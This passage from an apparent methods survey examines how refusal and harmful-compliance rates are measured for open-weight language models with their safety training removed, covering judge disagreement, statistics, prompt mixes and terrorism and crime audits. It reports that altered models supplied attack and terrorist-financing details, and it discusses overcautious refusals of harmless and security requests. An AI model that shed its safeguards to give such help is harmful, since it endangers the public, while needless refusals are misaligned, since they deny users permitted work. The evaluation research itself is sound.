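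The two classifiers also lead to different conclusions about what the alteration did. Among responses that weren't refusals, the HarmBench classifier labelled 79.0% harmful for the original models and about the same share, 75% to 77%, for the altered ones. On that evidence, the altered models answer more often, but their answers are no more harmful. The share of these responses that WildGuard labelled harmful rose from 29.6% to between 56% and 59%, which suggests that the answers also became more harmful. The HarmBench classifier counts even failed attempts as harmful, which may explain why its share was already high for the original models.

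The HarmBench classifier labelled between 48.1% and 88.8% of non-refusals as harmful, depending on the altered model, while WildGuard labelled between 15.8% and 75.9%. A model that refuses 10% of requests has a harmful-response rate of 90% multiplied by this share, which could be from 43% to 80% with the HarmBench classifier and from 14% to 68% with WildGuard.

Those ranges are wider than they need to be, because the lowest shares come from models that refuse many requests. The 48.1% comes from a version of OLMo 2 that refused a third of the requests, and the 15.8% appears, from the published rates, to come from a version of Gemma 4 that refused 90%. Sixteen of the 42 altered models refused less than 15%. Dividing their harmful-response rates by their non-refusal rates gives shares of roughly 57% to 89% with the HarmBench classifier and 40% to 76% with WildGuard. A model that refuses 10%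 of requests and otherwise resembles these sixteen would have a harmful-response rate of 51% to 80% with the HarmBench classifier, or 36% to 68% with WildGuard.

Refusal rates are weak evidence of which of two models produces more harmful responses. An altered Qwen2.5-7B refused 13.8% of the requests and an altered Qwen3.8-27B refused 14.0%, but the HarmBench classifier labelled 71.5% of the smaller model's responses harmful and 48.6% of the larger model's.

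The choice of label can reverse a comparison. Young made 21 comparisons, each between the older and newer release in a pair after the same kind of alteration. One altered Qwen2.5-32B refused 42.7% of requests and its newer counterpart refused 38.0%, so the newer model seems to have lost more of its safety training. But the HarmBench classifier labelled 44.5% of the older model's responses harmful and 39.9% of the newer model's, so the newer model seems safer. Both differences are statistically significant. Using the HarmBench label instead of refusals changed the sign or significance of 5 of the 21 comparisons, and using WildGuard's harm label changed 6.

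All three labels gave the same pooled conclusions, including that newer releases did not consistently keep more refusals. The choice of label therefore affects a study that averages over many models less than one that compares two models.

### Keyword counts that match only on average

The keyword list did not miss refusals that WildGuard found. Young had expected it to, because the software that altered the models searched for settings that produced few of the 33 keywords on a separate set of prompts, and a model can avoid the listed phrases and still not help.

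| Text searched for keywords | Refusals by keyword | Refusals by WildGuard |
|---|---|---|
| First 100 tokens | 32.0% | 31.5% (on the full response) |
| First 256 tokens | 36.0% | 32.1% (on the same 256 tokens) |
| Full response, up to 512 tokens | 39.9% | 31.5% |

At 100 tokens, the length the software uses, the keyword count and WildGuard give averages over the 42 altered models that differ by half a point. For individual models, the two methods differ by an average of 7.0 points. The keyword count was significantly higher in 14 models and significantly lower in 11.

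Keyword matching makes two opposite errors that cancel out in the mean. When it searched only the first 100 tokens, its refusal rate was 11.0 points higher than WildGuard's on responses that ran into the 512-token limit and 10.4 points lower on responses that ended earlier. The keyword list includes words such as "illegal" and "harmful", which often appear as warnings in long answers. Of the responses that only the full-response keyword search labelled as refusals, about 91% contained warning words but no statement that the model was declining, by a rough automatic count. In shorter responses, the search probably misses refusals because a model can decline in words that aren't on the list.

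Whether the errors cancel depends on which models are in the sample. For the eight altered models that other people published, the full-response keyword count gave a refusal rate of 22.9% and WildGuard gave 6.4%. These models rarely refuse but often add warnings, so the keyword count overstates how often they refuse.

### Cohen's kappa

Two judges who each label most responses as refusals will often agree by luck. Cohen's kappa corrects for this. If $p_o$ is the share of responses on which the judges agree and $p_e$ is the share on which they would agree if each kept its own refusal rate but assigned labels at random, then

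$$\kappa=\frac{p_o-p_e}{1-p_e}.$$

A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means no more than chance would give. For the 42 altered models, the full-response keyword list and WildGuard gave the same label to 71.7% of responses. With refusal rates of 39.9% and 31.5%, chance agreement is $0.399\times0.315+0.601\times0.685=53.7\%$, so

$$\kappa=\frac{0.717-0.537}{1-0.537}\approx0.39 .$$

Kappa was 0.73 for the original models. The keyword list was therefore a much poorer substitute for WildGuard on the altered models, which are the ones that studies of safety removal need to evaluate.

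Kappa can also fall without the judges getting worse, because chance agreement is high when nearly every response has the same label. On the eight models published by other people, the keyword list and WildGuard agreed on about 79% of responses, more than on Young's own altered models, but kappa was only 0.18. *Locating and Steering Refusal Beyond Attention* (2026) reports that human raters agreed on whether the text was coherent for 85.2% of responses, but kappa was only 0.24 because almost all of the text was coherent. Safety-removed models that hardly ever refuse will tend to produce low kappas for this reason alone, so a study should report raw agreement and each judge's refusal rate with kappa.

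### How well do the judges agree with people?

Young cites kappas of 0.37 for keyword matching, 0.61 for WildGuard and about 0.81 for language models trained as judges, all measured against human labels. These figures come from *SORRY-Bench* (Xie, Qi and colleagues, 2024), a set of 440 unsafe requests, ten for each of 44 topics. Six of its authors labelled 7,040 responses, half to the original requests and half to reworded or translated versions. A response counted as fulfilment if it gave substantial content that directly helped with the request. Everything else counted as refusal, including nonsense and polite agreement with no content. Xie, Qi and colleagues used 2,640 labels to train judges and tested every judge on the other 4,400.

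| Judge | Kappa against human labels |
|---|---|
| Keyword list | 0.37 |
| Llama Guard 2 | 0.39 |
| HarmBench classifier | 0.53 |
| WildGuard | 0.61 |
| GPT-4o with instructions | 0.79 |
| Five language models trained on the human labels | 0.81 to 0.84 |

The trained judges had an advantage in this test because they learned the SORRY-Bench definition of a refusal from other responses to the same 440 requests. WildGuard and the HarmBench classifier had learned different definitions from different data, so part of the gap between 0.61 and 0.81 probably reflects the difference in definitions rather than in skill. The SORRY-Bench definition also lowers the keyword list's score, since it counts nonsense as refusal even though nonsense contains no refusal phrase.

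WildGuard's agreement with human labels varies greatly with the responses being labelled. In *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models* (2026), three authors labelled responses to XSTest, and WildGuard matched their consensus on 96.3% of them, with a kappa of 0.93. Keyword matching reached a kappa of 0.80. Those figures exclude the responses on which the annotators disagreed, which are the hard ones. *SoSBench* (2025) compared WildGuard's labels with human labels on requests about hazardous science and found an accuracy of only 62%. A judge's kappa on one prompt set is therefore weak evidence about its errors on another.

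None of these figures settles how accurate WildGuard is on altered models. Young had no human labels and says that nobody has validated WildGuard on their output. Sokhansanj at least compared GPT-5 with hand labels on responses from the models under test. An unvalidated judge matters more after safety removal than before, as a small calculation shows. Let $r$ be the true refusal rate, $a$ the share of real refusals that the judge recognises, and $f$ the share of other responses that it mistakes for refusals. The measured rate is

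$$\hat r=a\,r+f(1-r).$$

With $a=95\%$ and $f=5\%$, an original model that refuses 80% of requests has a measured refusal rate of 77%. An altered model that refuses 5% has a measured rate of 9.5%, almost twice the true rate. If the altered model attaches more warnings to its answers and $f$ rises to 10%, its measured rate is 14%, and a reader may conclude that much of the safety training survived.

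Some evidence suggests that automatic judges undercount compliance. For *Door-in-the-Face Requests and Refusal Behaviour in Large Language Models* (2026), an author labelled 100 responses, chosen mostly from cases likely to confuse a judge, without seeing the automatic verdicts. The author's labels differed from the automatic ones on 8 of the 89 responses on which two automatic judges had agreed. In 7 of those 8, the author saw compliance where the judges had recorded a full or partial refusal. Young cites tests by Eiras and colleagues in which rewriting harmful responses as stories raised the share that WildGuard missed from 2% to 12%, and the share that the HarmBench classifier missed from 12% to 36%.

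WildGuard and Qwen3Guard had a kappa of 0.90 on the original models' responses and 0.82 on the altered models', but a second judge is a limited check because two classifiers with similar training can make the same mistakes. This is a particular risk for the OLMo results, since WildGuard and OLMo have the same developer and OLMo's published training data includes about 50,000 prompts from the collection used to train WildGuard. Averaged over three related alterations, the newer OLMo model refused 36.9 points more often than the older one by WildGuard's labels and 32.3 points more often by Qwen3Guard's. The shared data can't account for most of a difference that large.

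Judges with similar averages can also disagree about individual responses. In *RAG-Safety-Bench* (2026), three safety classifiers flagged 14%, 17% and 20% of the responses as unsafe. Fleiss's kappa, which measures agreement among more than two judges, was only 0.56 across four sets of labels.

As a remedy, Young suggests that people label a small sample of responses for each pair of releases, with 100 on which the judges disagree and about 50 on which they agree. If a judge is wrong on about 10% of the disputed responses, 100 labels would be enough to estimate that rate to within 6 percentage points. The other 50 would reveal errors that the judges share.

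### Two hundred prompts about code

The prompt set can matter as much as the judge. The table shows, in percentage points, how much more often the newer release refused than the older one after alteration. Each figure averages three related alterations, or four for the small Qwen pair.

| Pair | 772 public prompts | 200 code prompts | All 972 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen, large | +11.0 | +9.4 | +10.7 |
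| Gemma | −6.8 | +49.3 | +4.7 |
| OLMo | +45.2 | +4.8 | +36.9 |
| Mistral Small | −1.6 | +0.2 | −1.2 |
| Qwen, small | +20.2 | +5.9 | +17.3 |

On all 972 prompts, the newer Gemma model kept slightly more of its refusals than the older one. The whole increase came from the malicious-code prompts, but on the four public sets the newer model refused less. The overall figure is a weighted average, $(200\times49.3-772\times6.8)/972=4.7$, so its sign depends on how many code prompts Young included. With 106 code prompts instead of 200, and the same behaviour, the difference would have been about zero. With fewer, the newer model would have looked easier to alter.

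The original Gemma models show the same pattern. The newer model's refusal rate was 27.0 points higher on the code requests and 5.7 points lower on the public ones, but only 1.0 point higher overall, so the total alone suggests almost no change.

Neither set of prompts is the correct one. The public sets appeared between August 2023 and April 2024, before the oldest model in the study, so a developer could have used any of them in safety training. Young published the code collection in May 2026, after every model except the newest Qwen had been released, but its prompts come from older public collections, so some developers may have seen those too. Of the 32 altered models in the four larger pairs, 15 refused none of the 200 code prompts, so these prompts can't show which of those 15 is more compliant. That probably explains why OLMo's large difference almost disappears on code.

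### Prompts that the alteration has already used

Sokhansanj avoided public prompts in case people had already used them to remove safety training. Young used public prompts and measured the overlap. The alterations that removed safety training used a collection of 520 prompts derived from AdvBench, and Young compared all 972 test prompts with that collection. Thirty-six matched exactly and eight nearly matched. Of these 44 prompts, 26 came from StrongREJECT, 17 from JailbreakBench and one from HarmBench. In the full set, the overlap can shift a compliance rate by at most 4.5 points, and only if the model would have refused all 44 prompts had the alteration not used the collection. For a study that tests with JailbreakBench alone, the limit would be 17 points.

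Dropping the 44 prompts changed each difference between releases by at most 1.9 points, but two comparisons were no longer statistically significant. The check only finds prompts with similar wording, so some prompts that make the same request in different words may remain.

Results on the prompts used for the alteration can also mislead for reasons other than overlap. For one altered Gemma 4 model, a keyword count found 28 refusals on 100 such prompts, while WildGuard found refusals in 0.6% of responses to the 972 test prompts. The two figures come from different prompts and different judges, and they suggest very different amounts of remaining safety training.

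### Answers cut short at 512 tokens

Setting the same length limit for every model, as HarmBench does, affects some models more than others, because a refusal usually fits in a few sentences while a compliant answer can run to pages. Depending on the model, 11% to 35% of responses to harmful prompts from Young's original models reached the 512-token limit, compared with 18% to 88% from the altered models. About two thirds of all the altered models' non-refusals stopped mid-answer.

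To see how much this mattered, Young reran the classifiers on only the first 256 tokens of each response. For the altered models, WildGuard's refusal rate rose by 0.6 points and the HarmBench classifier's harmful rate fell by 1.6 points. WildGuard can evidently identify most refusals from the opening, so the limit hardly affects refusal rates. Harm labels are more sensitive to it, and the harmful rate fell significantly in 24 of the 74 models, by up to 9.3 points.

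If cutting responses from 512 to 256 tokens hides some harmful content, a 512-token limit probably hides a little too, mostly in the altered models. Harmful-response rates measured this way are more likely too low than too high. Young didn't generate longer responses, so the size of the error is unknown.

### What a paired test covers

Two models that answer the same prompts will both refuse many of them and both answer many others. Only the prompts on which they differ help to show which model refuses more. Let $b$ be the number that only the older model refuses and $c$ the number that only the newer one refuses. If neither model were more inclined to refuse, each of these $b+c$ prompts would be equally likely to fall on either side, like a coin toss. The exact McNemar test gives the probability of a split at least as uneven as the observed one:

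$$p=2\sum_{k=0}^{\min(b,c)}\binom{b+c}{k}\frac{1}{2^{\,b+c}}$$

when $b$ and $c$ differ.

Two of Young's comparisons show why the counts are needed. In one altered Qwen pair, the older model alone refused 157 prompts and the newer model alone refused 111. In one altered Gemma pair, the numbers were 206 and 160. In both pairs, the newer model refused 46 fewer prompts than the older one, a difference of 4.7 percentage points. But the Qwen models disagreed on 268 prompts and the Gemma models on 366, so the same difference is stronger evidence of a real change in the Qwen pair (p ≈ 0.006) than in the Gemma pair (p ≈ 0.019).

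When many tests are run, some will look significant by chance. Young ran 23 tests in this group and used Holm's correction, which multiplies the smallest p-value by 23, the next by 22, and so on. The corrected values for the two comparisons are 0.041 and 0.093, so only the Qwen difference is below the usual threshold of 0.05. Others can repeat the tests or try a different one because Young published the judges' labels for every prompt, though not the responses.

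### Running the alteration again

The McNemar test treats the two models as fixed and checks whether other prompts would give the same result. It can't show whether repeating the alteration would give the same result. Greedy decoding makes a finished model's responses repeatable, but the alteration has random steps, so a second run produces a different model.

Young repeated ten alterations of the small Qwen models with a new random seed. The refusal rate changed significantly every time, by a median of 9.4 points and a maximum of 25.2. For one kind of alteration, the newer model's refusal rate was 14.2 points higher than the older model's in the first run, but the two rates were equal in the second.

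If $d_i$ is the change in the refusal rate between the two runs of alteration $i$, the standard deviation of a single run is

$$\sigma=\sqrt{\frac{1}{2n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}d_i^2}\approx 9.2\text{ points}\qquad(n=10).$$

The 2 accounts for the random variation of two runs in each $d_i$. Comparing an older with a newer model also involves two runs, so that difference has a standard deviation of $9.2\times\sqrt2$, or about 12.9 points. A difference therefore has to exceed roughly 26 points to stand out from the variation between runs. By the corrected McNemar test, 12 of the 16 comparisons in the larger pairs were significant, but only 5 exceeded 26 points. The significant Qwen difference was 4.7 points.

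Even the 26-point threshold is uncertain. Young ran the larger alterations only once and had to assume that they vary as much as the small ones. Three of the ten repeats also differed in a technical setting, and without them the standard deviation is 7.2 points. Refusal rates near 0% or 100% probably vary less than those in the middle, so Young tried a second statistical model, in which the standard deviation is about $0.83\,p(1-p)$ for a refusal rate $p$, or 21 points at 50% and 4 points at 5%. Under that model, only one of the 16 differences stands out, an OLMo pair in which refusals rose from 3.6% to 65.0%. Ten repeats were too few to show which statistical model fits better.

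Results vary between people as well as between runs. One of Young's altered copies of Qwen3.8-27B refused 40.4% of the test prompts, while a copy someone else had published, made with the same software and default settings, refused 26.4%. Sokhansanj's two altered copies of Qwen2.5-32B were also 14 points apart.

The number of model families limits the general conclusion more than the number of prompts does. Averaged over the four larger pairs and the three related alterations, newer releases refused 12.8 points more than older ones, but the 95% interval runs from −13.9 to 39.5. Nearly all the uncertainty comes from differences between the pairs, so another thousand prompts would barely narrow the interval.

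### Why two labels may be too few

If the only labels are "refused" and "not refused", garbled text, unfinished answers and misunderstandings have to be given one or the other. Young therefore also sorted responses into four classes, using checks applied in a fixed order. A program first marks a response as degenerate if it is empty, highly repetitive or mostly unprintable. Any other response is a refusal if WildGuard classifies it as one. The remaining responses are complete compliance if the model finished and incomplete compliance if it reached the length limit.

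At most 0.6% of responses from any original model or any of the 42 altered models were degenerate, so garbled text had almost no effect on these compliance rates. Sokhansanj found a somewhat higher share, 3.2% for nonsense and errors combined, in models that other people had altered and often compressed. A separate class for degenerate responses is still useful, because researchers can't know the share is small until they count.

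Young's check looks only at the form of the text. A fluent answer to the wrong question passes it. Maddula (2026), in *Quad-State Safety Evaluation of Open-Weight Large Language Models on Non-Canonical Inputs*, proposes four states that depend on whether the model understood the request:

- Harmful compliance: the model understood the request and gave practical help with it, even if it added a warning.
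- Safe response: the model understood and gave no such help. It may have refused, explained the danger or suggested something safer.
- Comprehension failure: the model misunderstood, for example by doing a different task or treating the request as harmless.
- Indeterminate: the response is empty, garbled or too incomplete to classify.

The table applies the definitions to some typical responses.

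| Response | Refused? | Young's class | Maddula's state |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain refusal | Yes | Refusal | Safe response |
| The same symbol repeated to the end | No | Degenerate | Indeterminate |
| A recipe in reply to a request for malicious code | No | Complete compliance | Comprehension failure |
| Working instructions that stop at the length limit | No | Incomplete compliance | Harmful compliance |

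Maddula tested five small original models on 300 harmful requests, first in plain English and then in six forms that were harder to read. In plain English, 22.9% of the 1,500 responses were harmful compliance and 0.3% were comprehension failures. In the least readable form, harmful compliance fell to 0.1%, but 65.6% of the responses were comprehension failures. Of the 343 responses that had been harmful in plain English, 299 became comprehension failures and only 34 became safe responses. A study that counted only harmful and other responses would mistake this for a large improvement in safety. If it counted refusals instead, it would record many of the comprehension failures as compliance.

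Comprehension failures were so rare in plain English that the extra state would have changed little in a test of intact models on ordinary prompts. It could matter more for altered models if alteration or heavy compression damages their understanding. Maddula didn't test any altered models, so how often that happens is unknown.

Finer labels are useful only if judges can apply them consistently. *You Shouldn't Have Asked* (2026) labels what the model did and, if it didn't comply, the reason it gave. A language-model judge matched the human labels with a kappa of 0.86 on each. Maddula's scheme did about as well overall, with a human annotator agreeing with the automatic labels on 93 of 100 randomly chosen responses, a kappa of 0.85. But they agreed on only 15 of 25 further responses, which Maddula picked because the judge had labelled them safe responses or comprehension failures on hard-to-read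 requests. Most often, they disagreed because the judge labelled a response a comprehension failure and the annotator labelled it safe. A short refusal gives almost no sign of whether the model understood the request, and Maddula's rule is to count it as safe.

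## Scores by subject, from terrorism to surveillance

In Young's study, 200 prompts about malicious code reversed a comparison between two Gemma models. Other tests suggest that scores can differ much more between subjects. In October 2026, Tech Against Terrorism, a British non-profit that counters terrorist activity online, released results on a single subject for more than 130 models, which it had sent hundreds of requests that someone planning an attack might make. According to CBS News' *Researchers asked AI models to help with terrorist operations* (2026), three in five models failed. A model failed if it gave one complete and specific answer about a mass-casualty subject, or if it scored below 90 out of 100 on the organisation's safety scale.

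### Three in five of which models?

News reports differ on which models the "three in five" figure describes. Anadolu Agency's Turkish headline, *Güvenlik önlemleri kaldırılan 5 yapay zeka modelinden 3'ü terörle ilgili testleri geçemedi* (2026), applies it to models whose safeguards had been removed, so a reader could easily conclude that the test covered five such models. The agency's English story, published by The Express Tribune as *3 in 5 AI models fail terrorism safety tests* (2026), applies it to all the models and adds that the safety-removed ones failed every test. Kitson (2026), in *Almost two-thirds of AI systems fail terrorism-related safety tests*, also reports that 60% of all the systems failed, including every safety-removed one.

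The Turkish version misreads the three-in-five figure. CBS News, which received the research from Tech Against Terrorism, gives it as a share of the whole group of models. If the figure had described only the altered models, two in five of them would have passed, but none did.

The correct figure, 60%, still doesn't show how often unaltered models fail, because it includes models with their safety training removed. Suppose 78 of 130 models failed, including all the altered ones. If 10 models were altered, 68 of the other 120 failed, or 57%. If 50 were altered, 28 of the other 80 failed, or 35%. Neither Kitson nor The Express Tribune gives the number of altered models, so readers can't calculate the failure rate of the unaltered ones.

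The 60% is also very different from a compliance rate, because the pass mark fails a model for a single bad answer. The share of failing models therefore rises with the number of mass-casualty requests in the test. If a model has an independent 1% chance of fully answering each such request, it has a 63% chance of failing a test with 100 of them and a 10% chance of failing a test with 10.

Meta's Llama 3.1 8B scored 97 on Tech Against Terrorism's safety measure before its safety training was removed and about 3 afterwards. The altered version gave details about attacks, terrorist financing and radicalisation that the original had refused to give. Dombrowski and colleagues found a similarly large change in the same model on biology questions. Tech Against Terrorism argues that the severity of a model's help matters more than how often it refuses, so its score may give more weight to the worst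 answers. A score of 3 therefore doesn't necessarily mean that the model complied with 97% of requests.

### The July pilot

Tech Against Terrorism had published a smaller pilot in July, and its director described the design in detail in *Guardrails Under Test* (Hadley, 2026). The organisation listed 152 ways to misuse AI for terrorism and tested 26 of them on 27 models. It wrote three versions of each request, with the user stating a harmful purpose, giving no purpose, or claiming to be a researcher. Each model got one attempt at each version, with no follow-up questions.

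Tech Against Terrorism's press release, *AI Terrorism Blind Spot* (2026), reports almost 2,500 prompts, while its director, Hadley, reports nearly 2,500 responses. Hadley's version is more plausible, because sending 2,500 prompts to each of 27 models would have produced 67,500 responses. About 2,500 responses is roughly 92 per model, or about 31 requests in three versions each, which is little more than one request for each of the 26 kinds of misuse.

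The models fully refused in 57% of responses, and in another 15% they opened with a refusal but then supplied the material. Keyword matching would probably have counted most of those as refusals too, giving a refusal rate of about 72%. Around a third of all responses gave an attacker usable help beyond what a web search would find.

Models refused about 80% of requests about explosives, but only about a third of those about edged weapons, improvised chemical weapons or acquiring firearms. They complied with roughly two thirds of requests about operational security and autonomous operations. With so few requests per subject, some of these differences may come from the wording of one or two requests. Wording affected compliance in the pilot, where it was 17% when the user stated a harmful purpose and 42% when the user claimed to be doing research, although the technical content was the same.

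Two of the 27 models were versions that other people had published with the safety training removed, and they complied with 89% and 100% of requests. If every model gave the same number of responses, leaving these two out would lower the share of responses that weren't full refusals from 43% to between 38% and 39%. This effect is modest, but it would be larger if altered models made up more of the sample.

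### Seven subjects and five unaltered models

A June 2026 audit, *Unpredictable Safety* (Bugaud, 2026), found an even wider range across subjects. It tested five open-weight models from Google, Alibaba, Mistral, Meta and DeepSeek, with 12 to 70 billion parameters and their original safety training intact. Bugaud ran them in a compressed, 4-bit format and without a system prompt, and either condition might affect refusals.

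The audit covers seven subjects with 20 scenarios each. Each scenario has two prompts, a request to analyse a harm and a request for help committing it. Each of the five models answered every prompt three times at a temperature of 0.7, for a total of 4,200 responses. Only the 2,100 responses to requests for help count towards the compliance rate. Gemma 3 27B, one of the tested models, graded each response from 1 to 5 for how much harmful guidance it gave, and a grade of 3 or more counted as compliance.

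The table shows the share of responses at or above three possible cut-offs. The bottom row is the plain average of the seven subjects.

| Subject | 2 or more | 3 or more (compliance) | 4 or more |
|---|---|---|---|
| Surveillance | 88.0% | 85.7% | 56.7% |
| Science fraud | 75.7% | 69.7% | 21.7% |
| Labour abuses | 66.7% | 49.7% | 5.7% |
| Election manipulation | 40.3% | 25.0% | 9.3% |
| Environmental crime | 34.0% | 24.7% | 0.7% |
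| Corruption | 45.3% | 21.7% | 3.3% |
| Human trafficking | 23.7% | 14.7% | 1.7% |
| Average | 53.4% | 41.6% | 14.2% |

Surveillance ranks first at every cut-off. Labour abuses are well above election manipulation at a cut-off of 3 but below it at a cut-off of 4, so many of the answers about labour must have been only moderately helpful.

Compliance also varied by subject within individual models. Llama 3.3 70B complied with no requests about environmental crime, 5% of those about trafficking and 52% of those about surveillance. Mistral Nemo 12B, the most compliant of the five, ranged from 27% on trafficking to 100% on surveillance.

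Bugaud chose the subjects partly for their legal status in the United States. Trafficking, corruption, environmental crime and election manipulation all have dedicated criminal laws and agencies to enforce them, while the science fraud and surveillance scenarios involve conduct that is widely considered wrong but has no dedicated criminal law. Developers may therefore have put less effort into training models to refuse it. Wording is another possible explanation. The surveillance and science fraud prompts more often present the task as an engineering problem and the user as an official or manager, which makes the requests look like ordinary work. Bugaud didn't test the same requests with and without that wording, so the audit can't separate the two explanations.

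The scores are somewhat uncertain because the judge's rubric differed by subject. A more lenient rubric for surveillance than for trafficking would widen the gap. Llama 3.3 70B regraded 140 responses and agreed closely with Gemma on which ones complied (a kappa of 0.90), but no person checked the grades. Grading errors seem unlikely to explain a 71-point gap, but they could easily change the order of subjects whose scores are a few points apart.

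Bugaud also sent the scenarios to five closed models from OpenAI and Anthropic through GitHub Copilot, a coding assistant with its own instructions and filters. Average compliance was 16.4% for science fraud, 9.4% for surveillance, and under 4% for every other subject. These rates are much lower than those of the open-weight models, which complied most often on surveillance and second most often on science fraud.

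### Splitting the variance

To compare the influence of subject, scenario and model, Bugaud split the variance of the results. There are 700 combinations of a model and a scenario. Let $y_{m,s}$ be the average result for model $m$ on scenario $s$, and $\bar y$ the average over all 700. The total variation is the sum of the squared distances from that average:

$$SS_{\text{total}}=\sum_{m,s}(y_{m,s}-\bar y)^2 .$$

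Part of this comes from differences between the averages for the seven subjects, $\bar y_k$, and part from differences between the averages for the five models, $\bar y_m$. A third part comes from differences between scenarios within the same subject:

$$SS_{\text{subject}}=100\sum_k(\bar y_k-\bar y)^2,\quad SS_{\text{model}}=140\sum_m(\bar y_m-\bar y)^2,\quad SS_{\text{scenario}}=5\sum_s(\bar y_s-\bar y_{k(s)})^2 .$$

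Here $k(s)$ is the subject of scenario $s$, and the multipliers are the numbers of combinations behind each average. Dividing each part by the total gives the published shares:

| Source of variation | Share of total |
|---|---|
| Subject | 35.6% |
| Scenario within a subject | 26.3% |
| Model | 14.6% |
| Remainder | 23.5% |

Bugaud attributes all of the remaining variation to particular models doing unusually well or badly on particular scenarios, but some of it must be random, since each result averages only three sampled responses.

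The prompt's subject and scenario together account for 62% of the variation, about four times as much as the choice of model. Two studies of the same five models could therefore report very different rates if they used different prompts.

The split apparently uses the grades from 1 to 5, not the compliance rates. Bugaud's total sum of squares is 785, while 700 results between 0 and 1 could have a total of at most 175. The published averages for the compliance rates give a subject part about 3.2 times as large as the model part, compared with 2.4 times for the grades.

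These percentages depend on the subjects and models sampled. Bugaud deliberately chose subjects that differ, which raises the subject share. The four least compliant subjects are within about 10 points of one another, so subject would have hardly mattered in an audit of those alone. Adding safety-removed copies of the five models would probably make model identity far more important.

Even subjects are fairly coarse categories. Within labour abuses, compliance ranged from 0% on exploiting migrants to 84.4% on monitoring workers. The second figure corresponds to 38 of 45 responses, which is what five models would give on three scenarios, so choosing three different scenarios could have changed it considerably.

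Because scenarios account for a large share of the variance, the published error margins are also too narrow. Bugaud calculated them by resampling combinations of model and scenario as if they were independent, but all five models answered the same 20 scenarios in each subject. Based on the published variance figures, and assuming the ratio is similar for compliance rates, resampling whole scenarios would make the intervals about 1.5 times as wide. The interval for surveillance would grow from 80–91% to about 77–94%, and that for trafficking from 10–20% to about 7–22%. Those two would still be far apart, but the intervals for labour abuses and science fraud would overlap, which makes Bugaud's division of the subjects into low, medium and high groups less certain.

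### One matched pair under two mixes

An overall compliance rate is a weighted average of the rates for each subject. If subject $k$ makes up a share $w_k$ of the prompts and the model complies with a share $C_k$ of them, then

$$C=\sum_k w_kC_k .$$

The weight given to each subject matters more when scores differ more between subjects. In an invented example, the original model complies with 10% of trafficking requests and 90% of surveillance requests, and the safety-removed version complies with 96% and 100%. The table gives their overall rates on two sets of 100 prompts.

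| Mix of prompts | Original | Safety-removed | Rise in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80 trafficking, 20 surveillance | 26.0% | 96.8% | 70.8 |
| 20 trafficking, 80 surveillance | 74.0% | 99.2% | 25.2 |

Removing the safety training seems to have had almost three times as large an effect with the first set as with the second. Nearly all of the difference comes from the original model, whose overall rate differs by 48 points between the two sets, while the altered model's differs by 2.4. Using a matched pair doesn't avoid this problem, because the mix changes the size of the rise even when both models answer the same prompts.

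An equally weighted average still depends on which subjects the researchers include. Bugaud's seven subjects average 41.6%, but the average falls to 27.2% without science fraud and surveillance.

### After safety training is removed

Compliance rates should differ less between subjects when the alteration works well, since no rate can exceed 100%. *One Pass to Break Them All* (Orr, 2026) reports that compliance across six harm categories rose from 5.8% to 98.0%, which leaves little room for differences between subjects. The safety-removed model that complied with every request in the terrorism pilot had the same rate on every subject. The one that complied with 89% of requests could still have refused every request on one of the smaller subjects.

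Less thorough alterations can leave refusals concentrated in a few subjects. Sokhansanj's safety-removed models still answered prompts about bias less often than other prompts, and Young's altered versions of the newer Gemma model kept far more of their refusals on malicious code than on the public prompts. If an alteration removes refusals on one subject but not another, the spread in scores across subjects can even widen.

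Bugaud tested no safety-removed models, so the audit does not show how much of its 71-point range would remain after safety training is removed. Researchers could measure the change by sending the same 140 scenarios to matched pairs of original and altered models. However, Bugaud has withheld the scenarios because they could serve as a catalogue of working harmful requests, so other researchers would have to write their own. The range would most likely be much smaller in thoroughly altered models, mainly because compliance would rise most on the subjects that the original models usually refuse.

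### Counting refusals of harmless requests

A model that refused every request would get a perfect score on all these tests. The Safety Index, which the benchmarking company Artificial Analysis launched on 1 December 2026, also counts how often a model answers harmless requests about the same kinds of harm. *Toward a safer future* (Artificial Analysis, 2026) explains that the index combines this rate with the refusal rate on harmful requests and gives refusals more weight. The results come from five evaluations, one of which uses common techniques for getting round refusals.

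If $R$ is the refusal rate on harmful requests and $H$ the compliance rate on harmless ones, an ordinary weighted average of the two is

$$S=wR+(1-w)H,\qquad w>\tfrac12 .$$

The table uses an invented weight of two thirds for refusals and five invented models.

| Model | Refuses harmful requests | Answers harmless requests | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Well-judged original | 95% | 95% | 95 |
| Overcautious original | 98% | 60% | 85 |
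| Refuses everything | 100% | 0% | 67 |
| Never refuses | 0% | 100% | 33 |
| Erratic | 25% | 50% | 33 |

A high score now requires a model to distinguish harmful requests from harmless ones. A test of harmful requests alone would have ranked the overcautious model above the well-judged one. Low scores are harder to interpret. The model that never refuses gets 33 points just for answering harmless requests, and the erratic model gets the same score while refusing a quarter of harmful requests and half of harmless ones. A reader who wants to know how a model behaves after its safety training is removed therefore needs separate refusal rates for harmful and harmless requests.

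The index also shrinks the differences between safety-removed models. Most of them will answer nearly all harmless requests, so their scores are close to $33+0.67R$, where $R$ is the percentage of harmful requests they refuse. Two such models that refuse 5% and 35% of harmful requests would score 37 and 57, a gap of 20 points instead of 30. If the index used a weighted harmonic mean, which is zero whenever either part is zero, a model that never refuses and a model that refuses everything would both score 0.

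The choice of subjects probably raises the scores of original models. Artificial Analysis limited the first version to harms that almost everyone condemns, leaving out subjects such as bias and manipulation, where the right response is a matter of judgement. Developers have good reason to train models thoroughly on the harms it included. In Bugaud's audit, the five models refused most often on subjects with dedicated criminal laws, so an index restricted to those subjects would have made all of them look safer.

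Artificial Analysis tests open-weight models on local machines without separate safety classifiers, to reflect what a motivated user could do. Such a user can also remove the safety training from the weights.

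## What equal compliance rates leave out

Two models with their safety training removed can comply with the same share of requests even if one gives working answers and the other gives confident nonsense. *A Few Steps Further* (2026), a paper on defences against the removal of safety training, defines the attacker's goal as a model that complies with harmful requests and keeps its general ability. A compliance rate measures only the first of these. To account for ability, Dombrowski and colleagues multiplied compliance by accuracy, and Hossain and colleagues discarded versions that had lost too much ability. Other researchers have reported compliance and ability side by side, which makes it easier to see how models with similar compliance differ.

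### Help with permitted tasks, and harm outside them

People who defend computer systems need help with tasks that resemble attacks, and safety-trained models sometimes refuse to help. When such a model fails a security test, it may lack the skill or may only have refused. In *Ablating Safety*, Isaac and Gervais (2026) reduced refusals in small open-weight models to see whether the models would succeed more often at legitimate security work, and what else would change.

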